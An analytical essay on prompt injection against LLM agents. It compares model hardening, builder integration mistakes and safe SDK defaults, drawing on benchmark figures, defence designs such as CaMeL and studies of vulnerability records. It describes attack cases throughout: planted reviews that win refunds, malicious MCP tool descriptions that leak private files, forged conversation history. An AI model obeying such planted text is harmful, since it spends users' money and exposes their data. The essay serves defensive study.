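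OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If robustness means the share of attacks resisted, just under 3% of the indirect attacks succeeded, nearly three hundred times the direct rate. This shows that hostile text an agent retrieves is much harder to defend against than hostile text its user types. The two companies used different attacks, so these results are harder to compare with Fable 5.1's and do not show that GPT-6 Sol is the weaker model.

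Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat compared what the three companies disclose. Anthropic published success rates for up to 200 attempts. OpenAI and Google did not, and Google gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3. An outside test such as Gray Swan's is more useful to a builder choosing between providers than any of the companies' own figures.

Some of the progress that people credit to models comes from the software around them. In many of its products, Anthropic runs detectors that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In late 2025, Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. Without safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against the newer and larger Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards lowered those rates to 2.0% and 1.4%. Adding the safeguards to Sonnet 4 reduced its rate by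 about twice as much as switching to Opus 4.5 did.

The same caution applies to Opus 5. The Decoder reported that no browser attack succeeded against it in 129 scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's September card describes browser attacks, first developed against Opus 4.7, that still succeed against more recent models when they run without additional safeguards. A builder who calls the model directly cannot assume that Anthropic's product safeguards are included. An improvement made through training protects every application that uses the model, but the lowest published attack success rates often come from tests of a whole product.

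### Repeated attempts

A low rate for one attempt may still be a high rate for a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker has a better than even chance after 69 attempts. If hardening cuts the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, reaching the same point takes 693 attempts.

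Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much weaker than others. If one agent in a hundred obeys every planted instruction and the rest obey none, the average success rate is 1%. But a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen agent have only a 1% chance of succeeding even once, because they work only if that agent is the weak one. When targets differ in this way, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the danger to a typical target.

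Gray Swan's results show a mild version of this. The formula predicts that Opus 5's attack success rate would rise from 0.4% for one attempt to 5.8% after fifteen, but Gray Swan measured 4.8%. For Fable 5, the formula predicts 8.6%, and Gray Swan measured 6.5%. Fable 5.1 fits the formula closely, but attackers succeeded in only five of its 7,124 runs, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

In an older test the gap was much wider. Superalign, a blog on AI security, quotes Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen, without safeguards. The automated attacker succeeded in 17.8% of cases on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 86% after ten and nearly 100% after 200, so in some scenarios every attempt evidently failed. For a coding agent with restricted tools, all 200 attempts failed, so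 the average is of little use to someone building that kind of agent.

An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so later attempts may succeed more often than earlier ones. VentureBeat cites a test by the firm Promptfoo in which the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. Jailbreaks differ from planted instructions, and an attacker who plants instructions often cannot see the agent's replies. But anyone who can get access to the same model can practise on it privately.

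Attempts on different victims are linked as well. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. At a success rate of 0.1%, the formula again gives a 63% chance that at least one agent obeys. But if all thousand agents use the same model and similar instructions, they will tend to either all resist the email or all obey it. This doesn't change the average number of victims, but it makes the worst case far larger. Hardening a widely used model benefits every application built on it, but those applications also share any weakness that remains.

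### Attackers' costs

Hardeners can accept all this and reply that security rarely means making an attack impossible. An attack is worth trying when

pV > c,

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of a success to the attacker and c is the cost of an attempt. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the rate for one attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. An attacker who was just breaking even would now need a prize about six times as large.

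Repeated attempts may also be harder and riskier for attackers outside the laboratory. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and can try many times. A real attacker usually does not know how the target agent is set up, and someone may notice each failure. David C likewise expects attackers to need practice, and advises builders to log failed tool calls so that they can spot an attack while the attacker is still refining it. This part of the hardeners' reply depends on builders recording failed attempts, since otherwise nobody will notice them.

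The reply works best where a successful attack is worth little. A dishonest customer might plant reviews to win $40 refunds on his own orders. Each attempt is worth 40 cents to him at a success rate of 1%, but only 4 cents at 0.1%, which is hardly worth the time it takes to write a review. If the target is a mailbox containing $100,000 worth of trade secrets, an attempt is still worth $100 at the lower rate, and sending an email costs almost nothing. Hardening would have to reduce the success rate, p, by several more orders of magnitude to make that attack unprofitable. The builder can reduce the value of a success, V, in an afternoon by giving the agent access only to the messages it needs.

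## The view that SDKs and APIs should be safe by default

Advocates of safe defaults want settings and interfaces to be secure unless the builder deliberately changes them. Even when narrowing an agent's access would take only an afternoon, the builder has to think of doing it, and an agent with too much access passes every ordinary test, so nothing draws attention to the problem. If access is narrow by default, a builder who forgets to set it gets a broken feature instead of a security hole, and learns the cause because the agent fails early.

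### Why a shared mistake points to the interface

If thousands of builders make the mistake of pasting reviews into the developer message, the SDK probably makes pasting easier than the alternative. Its maker can fix that in one release, so that each builder doesn't have to learn to avoid the mistake separately.

Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 80.5% of the vulnerable skills exposed information, and traces this to frameworks that capture whatever a skill's program prints and insert it into the model's context. Programmers often print values while debugging, and in a skill this can expose a password to the model. The paper recommends that frameworks remove recognisable credentials from the output before the model receives it, which would protect skills even if their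 authors never think about the problem.

Safe defaults have encouraging precedents in older software. Many web templates encode text unless the programmer asks for raw markup. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), a safe default kept both groups of programmers from writing code that accepts every security certificate.

Safe defaults are hard to design because an SDK maker knows less about the application than its builder does. When a library receives a string, its code has no way to determine whether the text is a shop's refund policy or a stranger's review. Defaults therefore work best when the danger is clear from the type of operation, and worst when it depends on who wrote the text.

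### Six candidate defaults

An API could keep the conversation history on its own server and accept only the newest message from outside. If the shop's application instead reloads the history from somewhere a customer can alter, the customer can forge a promise from the agent. Microsoft warns users of its Agent Framework, an SDK for building agents, that restoring a session from an untrusted source amounts to accepting untrusted input. It adds that someone who compromises the storage could change message roles to gain authority. Keeping the history on the API's server prevents the forgery but doesn't remove any planted review the agent has already read. It also means that the provider holds the customers' conversations and that the builder finds it harder to trim them or switch providers.

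An SDK could also confine retrieved text to tool messages, which would prevent the most obvious form of role misassignment. The benefit depends on how well the model respects roles, so this default needs a hardened model. It would also take authority away from text that should have some, such as the rule about photographs of broken kettles, and the builder would have to restore that authority explicitly. Microsoft's framework has a weaker default, which gives the user role to text that arrives without a role. This keeps such text out of the system message, but a review with the user role would still have as much authority as the customer's own request under OpenAI's ordering.

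Denying tools until the builder grants them matters most for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. One MCP server may offer dozens of tools, and a builder who needs only one can easily connect them all. A list of permitted tools stops the agent from using the rest. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) compared agents with and without access lists on 24 tasks. The lists lowered task success by 13 percentage points, but the result changed on only three tasks. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 25 points to no loss, so the true effect could be small.

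Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do even through a tool it is permitted to call. For example, a credential might allow access to only one customer's orders and expire after ten minutes. OpenAI offers an optional vault in its Agents API that matches each credential to the address of the server it belongs to. This keeps one server from receiving another's credential, but it doesn't limit what the credential can access, which may be the whole order database. Only the database's owner can issue a narrower credential. Doing so takes work, and a task that runs longer than expected may lose access partway through.

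Requiring approval before irreversible actions lets a person stop a bad refund, but it takes up that person's attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes how one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code. The paper compares this to browser security warnings, which users dismissed more than 90% of the time. Approval protects the shop only when the person approving has the right to spend its money. If the SDK shows the prompt to whoever is in the conversation, the customer will be approving her own refund.

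Finally, an SDK could encode the model's output for display by default and provide raw markup only if the builder asks for it. If the builder forgot about encoding, the agent's answers would lack links and lists, but they wouldn't run strangers' scripts.

Images and links remain hard to secure, even for a careful SDK maker. OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a check against a list of trusted sites can miss the real destination. This weakens NVIDIA's recommendation to use a list of approved sites. OpenAI can go further inside ChatGPT, where it runs outside developers' interface components in a sandbox it controls and gives them no permissions beyond those their tools declare. An SDK maker doesn't have that control over the shop's website.

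### Architectures that limit what untrusted text can influence

Even with all six defaults in place, a model's output still determines what an agent does next after the model has read hostile text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) proposed removing that control from the model. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current models, so they describe six patterns for building agents with more limited capabilities.

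The simplest design is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's agent built this way could send a customer a link to her last order or to the password page. Because the agent would never see product reviews, they could not influence it, but it also could not tell her whether other customers had reported cracked lids.

With plan-then-execute, the model must commit to its list of tool calls before it reads any of their results. If a user asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to the boss, a malicious calendar entry can change the body of the email but cannot add a second email to someone else.

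The map-reduce pattern suits the kettle reviews. The application uses a separate model call, without tools, to check whether each review reports a cracked lid. The model may answer only yes or no. Ordinary code checks that each answer is in that form and counts the results. A hostile reviewer can falsify only one answer, so the application can safely pass the count, unlike a free-text summary, to the agent that handles refunds. The shop pays for several dozen extra model calls, and the agent can no longer pass on a reviewer's tip about where to buy a new lid.

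Willison's dual-LLM pattern from 2023 is more general. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a named variable. The privileged model can pass that variable to a tool without receiving its contents, and ordinary code fills in the value when the tool runs. Code-then-execute extends this by having the privileged model write its whole plan as a program.

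Context minimisation addresses direct injection. For example, a customer might ask for a car quote and also try to talk the agent into a large discount. The application first has the model turn the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's message, so the demand is no longer in the model's context when it writes the quote.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute system. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, called it "an important advance". The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever it needs something from untrusted text. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and permitted uses, and a policy function checks those labels before every tool call.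 The shop could require that the amount of a refund come from the order database, and the refund would then be blocked if any part of the amount came from a review.

### What the strict designs cost

Researchers usually use AgentDojo to measure how much these defenses reduce task completion. The benchmark consists of everyday tasks, such as handling email and booking travel, with text planted to divert the agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's completion rate as 67%, but Wang and colleagues give 77%.

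Later tests found heavier losses. *SPA* (2026) tests an agent that plans before it reads anything untrusted, both with and without rules on information flow. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) each compare CaMeL with a new system. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares the rules of FIDES, another strict design, with a looser policy based on where data comes from.

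| Test | Tasks completed, strict rules | Tasks completed, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *SPA* | 29.0% | 53.0% (same agent, rules off) |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | 37.5% (CaMeL) | roughly double (new system) |
| *SecureClaw* | 29.9% (CaMeL) | 60.8% (new system) |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 33.2% (FIDES rules) | 62.5% (looser policy) |

Researchers promoting a new system have little reason to make an old one perform well, and the *SecureClaw* team had to adapt CaMeL to its test. But the four results are close together, and the *SPA* team's own agent lost almost half its completed tasks when the team switched on rules. FIDES illustrates why, because its rules forbid consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. An agent that had read one review could not pay any refund, even a deserved one.

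The *SPA* results also show that the rules added little protection in that test. Planning first had already stopped nearly all attacks, and adding the rules cut the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero while lowering task completion by 24 points. That would be a poor tradeoff for a shop with a fifty-dollar cap. It might be a better one for a bank, especially since an attacker who knew the design would try to corrupt the contents of planned actions instead of adding new ones.

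AgentDojo may overstate how well defences of every kind work. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced tasks that require agents to adjust more as they work. A version of SecAlign, the preference-training method, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but 53.4% on the new benchmark, and the attack success rate rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. An undefended GPT-4o completed about half the tasks on both benchmarks.

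Planning ahead is hardest for an agent that works through a screen, because it cannot know in advance what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for the situations the agent might meet. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a new action, but could still deceive the model that looks at the screen. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could steer the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan.

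Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL's use of two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and they note that someone has to maintain a separate policy function for every tool. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it would not protect against a customer who lies about a lid.

### What ships today

None of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026 let users label data as trusted or untrusted. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while running, and 14 accepted written policies. Wang and colleagues doubt that effort alone explains the absence of labels, because nobody has adopted the easier versions either. They suspect that users do not think about data in those terms. Losing half of an agent's completed tasks would be enough reason for a company not to offer labels.

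SDK makers mostly provide components and leave builders to put them together. Microsoft calls security a "shared responsibility". Its Agent Framework runs every tool without approval unless the builder requires approval, sets no limits on the length of input or output, and leaves builders to sanitise the model's output. It does keep sensitive data out of logs by default.

OpenAI's defaults differ between products. When a builder connects a remote MCP server through OpenAI's Responses API, the API asks for approval by default, according to developer documentation from the software company Probo. This default is safe, but OpenAI turns it off in its own sample code. The sample only searches public documentation, and OpenAI elsewhere tells builders to keep approval on for tools that can change data. But if a builder copies the sample and swaps in a refund tool, that tool will also run without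 approval.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the builder marks each tool that needs approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that automatic input checks cover only the first agent in a chain, and output checks cover only the agent that gives the final answer. A tool used in between, such as one that issues refunds, needs its own check, though a builder who adds both input and output checks might reasonably believe that they cover it. Applications also do not inherit the automatic review that OpenAI provides in Codex, its coding agent.

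OpenAI relies on advice to builders about which message role untrusted text should have. According to the security firm PromptArmor, the company's recommendations for its Agent Builder include keeping untrusted variables out of developer messages. LangChain, whose framework works with models from many providers, lets builders require approval for all of an MCP server's tools, none of them, or a chosen set.

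Anthropic and Google make more of these choices in their coding agents than SDK makers do for builders. According to Wang and colleagues, Claude Code can use the operating system's isolation features, and Google's Gemini CLI uses ordinary code to enforce rules from a configuration file. Claude Code also reads plain-language rules from a project file but relies on the model to enforce them on itself, which Wang and colleagues consider "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

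### Seven programs that use the same protocol

MCP standardises the connection between a model and its tools, but programs that use it can differ greatly in how they protect their users. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tested seven such programs in November 2025. They set up a malicious server whose tool descriptions contained hidden instructions, then made an innocent request in each program. "Unsafe" means that the attack succeeded undetected, and "partial" means that it met some warning or limit.

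| Program | Read private files | Log the user's activity | Create a deceptive link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
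| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Cursor asked the user for approval before running the tool. The user saw a request to add two numbers and approved it without seeing that the model was also sending the tool the contents of private files. An approval prompt that hides what the tool will receive gives very little protection.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the weaknesses to design decisions, such as trusting a server's descriptions of its tools, rather than to programming errors. Five of the seven programs accepted these descriptions without checking them, which supports the case for safe defaults. The failure of deceptive links in Claude Code and Gemini CLI also supports it. The text-only terminal did not display them as links, so the model did not need to recognise the deception.

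Many of the other good results came from the models. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue kept private files safe because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to read them, which is evidence for hardening. Cursor used a default selection of several models, so its failures could reflect the program, the models or both. Claude Code also used Sonnet 4.5 but did worse than Claude Desktop on private files, which suggests that the program makes some difference even with the same model. The programs and models are now a year old, and the researchers judged sandboxing from documentation without testing it, so the table is a poor guide to which program to choose today.

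### Checks before release

An SDK maker who cannot prevent a mistake may still be able to warn the builder about it. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a program that inspects an agent's Python code and MCP configuration before release. The program finds the functions the builder has exposed as tools and traces whether their inputs can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. It also looks for user text inserted into system prompts, passwords left in files, and servers with access to too much of the disk.

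Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 known flaws in 22 samples and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose checkers, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 with no false alarms. Agent Audit scanned 22,000 lines in under a second, so a company could run it on every change and block a release that fails. But Zhang and colleagues assembled the test themselves, and their program follows data only within one function. If the shop's builder fetched reviews in one function and built the prompt in another, Agent Audit could miss the connection.

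A scan of the code also cannot show whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. The model may never call the vulnerable tool, or another check may stop the attack. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore maps possible routes from outside input to dangerous operations and then tries them on the running agent. On Langflow, it confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, while Agent Audit produced no valid findings. It confirmed 44 more across five other popular open-source agents, and 12 of the reported issues have received CVEs. An audit took 40 minutes on average, which is too slow for every change but reasonable before a release.

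### Where the three views part

People who blame builders, models or SDKs can each explain the forty-dollar refund, so a single case will not settle the argument. However, the three views lead to different factual predictions.

If builders are mostly at fault, vulnerability records should consist largely of flaws in application code, even if the people who keep them also listed flaws in models. Correct integration should also make attacks succeed much less often, for example when a builder moves a planted review from the developer message to a tool message and keeps the same model. Hardeners would expect the drop to depend on how well the provider trained the model to respect roles, and to be small if the model obeys the review in either place.

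The case for safe defaults depends on builders usually keeping the settings they receive. It is weak if they switch off protections as soon as these get in the way, as the shop might well do with approval for refunds.

A count of flaws is also a poor measure of damage, because attackers never use most flaws. To compare the remedies, we need to look at incidents in which somebody lost money or data and ask which change would have prevented the loss. At least three changes would each have prevented the forty-dollar refund: a model that ignored the planted review, an agent that received only a count of cracked lids, or an approval prompt that the shop had left on and a clerk had read.

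## What vulnerability records show about where the faults lie

Vulnerability records consist largely of flaws in application code, as people who blame builders would expect. But most of those flaws have little to do with the model. Programmers make the same mistakes in ordinary websites, such as letting a visitor open files outside the folder meant for visitors.

### Where the recorded flaws are

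The most detailed count comes from Fudan University. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues studied the 50 agent projects with the most stars on the code-sharing website GitHub. They found 221 vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue, the projects' own security advisories and their public bug reports, then worked out which part of the software contained each one.

| Part of the application | Flaws | Specific to agents |
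|---|---|---|
| User interface | 95 | 0 |
| Tools | 68 | 52 |
| Display of results | 29 | 3 |
| Document retrieval | 12 | 12 |
| Parsing of model output | 7 | 7 |
| Prompt management | 5 | 5 |
| Model component | 3 | 3 |
| Outside the application | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 221 | 82 |

Shen and colleagues call a flaw specific to agents if an attacker can exploit it only through the prompts, the model or the document retrieval, which ordinary applications lack. They found 82 such flaws, or 37.1%. The right-hand column shows the result of applying their definition to each part of the application.

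In the user interface, 34 flaws let people do things they were not authorized to do, 33 came from unchecked paths to files and other resources, and 28 were other familiar web vulnerabilities. The builders could have avoided these flaws, but they are hardly integration mistakes, because the builders would have needed to avoid them even in an application with no model. The same is true of most of the display flaws, since 25 of the 29 let a script run in someone's browser without involving a model.

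The model matters most in faults involving tools. In 52 of the 68 cases, the application passed the model's output to a tool without filtering it, the most common single cause in the study.

Only five flaws were in prompt management, the code that assembles the text a model receives. That is surprisingly few, given how easily a builder can paste reviews into a developer message, but it may reflect how researchers classify flaws. For example, one of the tool flaws was in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data. One of its modules turned users' questions into database queries. It put the question in the same block of text as the instructions for writing the query, and a user could get the model to write a command that deleted a table. Shen and colleagues classed this as a tool flaw because the damage happened when the application ran the query, but they could also have classed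 it as a prompt flaw because the module didn't clearly separate the instructions from the question.

### How many flaws a perfect model would remove

If every model in these 50 projects had been immune to prompt injection, the 139 flaws that are not specific to agents would remain, so immunity would have removed at most 37% of the total.

The true figure is probably lower, because attackers can exploit some of the 82 agent-specific flaws without fooling a model. For example, a LangChain component collected a website's pages by following the site's own list of addresses. It did not check where the addresses led, so a hostile site could make it fetch pages from a company's internal network. The fetching happened before any model read the pages.

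Harmful text came out of the model in 62 of the flaws, or 28% of the total. Of these, 52 were in tools, 7 in parsing and 3 in display. Some of the five prompt flaws may also have depended on a misled model, and including all five would raise the figure to 30%.

Even with a perfect model, some of those would remain. Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker may be a legitimate user, and a model that resists prompt injection may still do what users ask. MetaGPT, an agent that writes software and tests it, has to run the programs it writes. If a user asks for a program that deletes old files, testing that program may delete files on the server. The model would be obeying a legitimate user, but that user should not have had so much power over the server. The remedy is to isolate the tests, which the model cannot do itself.

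People who blame builders should be careful with this result, though. By the same reasoning, perfect builders would have removed 219 of the 221 flaws, but the count is that high only because Shen and colleagues looked for flaws in applications. The 37% is an upper limit on the share of application flaws that a better model could have made harmless. It doesn't measure the share of successful attacks that a better model would have stopped.

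The percentage also depends on which software researchers include. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, requiring the attack to depend on something the model does. The team collected 2,888 vulnerability records from 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software. Five researchers examined the records and judged 2,772 to be unrelated to language models. The remaining 116 form a data set called LiLCVE, in which 41 attacks need the model to act and 75 do not.

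Those 41 flaws make up 35% of LiLCVE, which looks close to the Fudan result, but only 1.4% of the records that Ma and colleagues started with. In an earlier data set that they cite, the attack needed a model in 11 of 1,229 cases. A broad sample of AI software contains many libraries that load files or train models but never give a model tools, so the attacks seldom involve a model. The Fudan sample is more relevant to agents because it contains projects that do give models tools.

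Flaws that depend on the model tend to be more dangerous than the rest. Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of their 41 model-dependent flaws were rated critical. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gap in severity between these and other flaws, but the gap is large in all of them. Model-dependent flaws are probably more severe because of what applications do with the model's output. In 20 of the 41 cases, the application executed code or expressions that the model had written, and in seven more it ran a database query. Another seven involved the model's choice of tools or arguments, and the last seven involved displaying or parsing its output. Counting every flaw equally therefore understates how much a better model could help.

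### Why some flaws stay open

Developers usually responded quickly to the reports that Shen and colleagues collected. They put some remedy in place within 60 days for 60.2% of the flaws but did nothing about 28.1%. The median time to a remedy was 11 days.

Developers attempted 159 remedies, and Shen and colleagues judged 73.0% of them effective. That includes 12 that work only if whoever installs the software configures it correctly, and without them the figure is 65%. Most of the failures came from filters that attackers could bypass. In 17 of the 43 failed cases, the developers had only published a warning or moved the risky code into a package labelled experimental.

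Flaws caused by unfiltered model output were especially hard to fix. They were less than a quarter of all the flaws but accounted for more than half of the failed fixes. Developers can add a list of forbidden operations, but attackers keep finding operations that are not on it, as LangChain's developers learned over several rounds of patches to a module that ran generated code. Permitting only a short list of operations is safer but removes much of what people wanted the tool to do.

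Some maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, have explained why they left flaws for others to deal with. A maintainer of Langflow, a program for assembling agents, did not think it worth changing a component that let users run code. The maintainer wrote that even a sandbox would not be enough because "there are too many ways to escape it", and that administrators should know not to let clients run code. MetaGPT's developers accepted that a report was reasonable "in a certain sense" but pointed to the trade-off between security and functionality. LlamaIndex said of its module for writing database queries that "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL", and that developers using the module were responsible for understanding the risks.

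LlamaIndex's position is partly right. Its maintainers cannot know which tables a shop wants to expose, while the shop's builder can connect the module through a read-only account limited to one customer's orders. Then no query the model writes can harm other customers. But the builder has to know that the module needs such an account. Shen and colleagues doubt that the people who install these programs know enough about security to configure them, and suspect that many will put convenience first.

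These replies also show why the Fudan counts are poor evidence against builders specifically. The 50 projects include frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex as well as finished applications. A flaw in a framework is the SDK maker's mistake, and every builder who uses the affected part inherits it. The published totals don't separate frameworks from applications, so advocates of safe defaults can claim an unknown share of the 221 flaws as support for their view.

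Ma and colleagues found the same conflict between security and functionality when they tested whether 20 combinations of coding agents and models could make the repairs. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, which is no longer among OpenAI's strongest. The combinations repaired LiLCVE flaws less often than conventional flaws. On average, 72.3% of their patches passed either the security tests or the functionality tests, but not both. Stronger models may do better, but when no patch can pass both sets of tests, someone will still have to decide how much of a feature to give up.

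### One flaw, several labels

The records can also be sorted by type of risk. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Security teams use its lists to set priorities. Two of the risks correspond closely to integration mistakes. "Excessive agency" means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs, and "improper output handling" means using a model's output without checking or encoding it.

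Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, used the 2025 version of OWASP's list to classify security advisories on GitHub. They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model software, excluded those for unrelated packages, and drew 100 at random from the remaining 260. Two researchers labelled each advisory independently and then settled disagreements. The table compares their results with the ranks in OWASP's 2025 and 2026 lists.

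| Risk | Advisories, out of 100 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 44 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| System prompt leakage (2026: hidden context exposure) | 0 | 7 | 8 |
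| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 12 | 5 | 10 |

The category figures add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories received more than one label. "Supply chain" covers risks from third-party models, data and packages. Its lead is less informative than it looks because GitHub's advisories concern published packages, and a flaw in a package is a supply-chain problem for everyone who installs it.

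Of the 18 advisories that involved prompt injection, ten also involved excessive agency and ten involved improper output handling, including seven that involved both. So in 13 of the 18, the attack relied on both a misled model and a choice in the software around it. People who want to harden models and people who blame builders can both cite these cases in support of their view.

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding error in software that uses language models. The most common errors were code injection, command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data, all of which are older than language models. This suggests that existing tools and training for programmers are still useful. The finding is weaker evidence that models add nothing new, because advisories classify flaws using categories that mostly predate language models, and they have no field for whether a model was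 involved. For example, an advisory for spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing, classifies the flaw as code injection. That correctly describes the error in the code but leaves out the prompt template through which an attacker would reach it.

For the 2026 list, OWASP compared its members' opinions with incident records for the first time. According to ReversingLabs, a security firm, the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and 6,639 of them had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents one-quarter.

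The vote mattered most for prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it kept first place, though it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach a public database because teams work hard to stop injection.

That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that vulnerability databases record the flaw somebody has to repair, and a prompt injection usually does its damage through another flaw. If a planted review made the shop's agent run a command on the shop's server, an advisory would probably list command injection. Five of the 18 prompt-injection advisories that Shifat and colleagues examined listed it. To tell the two explanations apart, OWASP would need to know how many prompt-injection attempts failed and what stopped them, but public databases do not collect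 that information.

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and the vote and the incidents largely matched on this. The result is the best support in the list for the view that builders give agents too much power. It fits a year in which many companies moved from chatbots to agents that can change files and send email. OWASP (2026) quotes a co-founder of the agent security firm Zenity, a supporter of the project, who sees the result as a sign of where companies should start. The firm sells products for this purpose, but its advice matches the long-standing rule of least privilege.

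Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop on the list. The drop seems to contradict the Fudan study, in which unfiltered model output was the most common cause. Invicti says that the danger has not shrunk but that other risks have become more urgent. Labeling may also have contributed to the drop. In the GitHub sample, eight of the 12 advisories about output handling also involved excessive agency. If the shop's agent passed an unchecked command to a tool that it didn't need, a classifier limited to one label could choose either risk, and the choice would raise that risk's rank relative to the other's. Neither OWASP's announcement nor Invicti's account gives the number of incidents in each category, which would show how close the ranks were.

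The mix of databases could also affect the ranking. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. A wrong answer is not normally a software vulnerability, so many of the misinformation incidents presumably came from the database of AI harms. With fewer records from that database, misinformation would have ranked lower, even if it were just as common in practice.

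OWASP nonetheless advises, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." It tells builders to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. That is sensible for builders, who cannot retrain the model. But the incident counts do not show that providers should stop trying, because the counts do not measure what a harder-to-fool model would have prevented.

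### What never enters the records

None of the three flaws that the Fudan study lists under the model is a weakness in a model. In two, the application loaded a model's settings from an untrusted source, and in the third, it failed to handle an error during the model's output. No entry records that a model obeyed someone it should have ignored, although dozens of the other flaws depended on a model doing so.

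The software in these records is also mostly open source. Anyone can read the code of a popular framework, and researchers can earn money or a reputation by finding flaws in it. The code for the shop's support agent is private. If its order look-up doesn't check who has logged in, the shop fixes its own server and has no reason to publish an advisory, since nobody else runs the code. Ownership checks and refund limits belong in private code like this, so public records probably miss many of the integration mistakes that matter most to customers.

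Even in open-source projects, some flaws are easier to find than others. Programmers have had automatic tools for finding unsafe file paths for years. Shen and colleagues explain that flaws involving the model are harder to test for, because a request can be phrased in endless ways and the same request can produce different output each time. AgentLens, the program that tries attack routes on running agents, confirmed 55 vulnerabilities in six projects, while the Fudan team found 62 flaws involving model output in the public records of 50 projects. The two counts do not cover the same kinds of flaw, but they are a reason to expect that the share of recorded flaws specific to agents will rise as programs like AgentLens spread, even if builders become no more careless.

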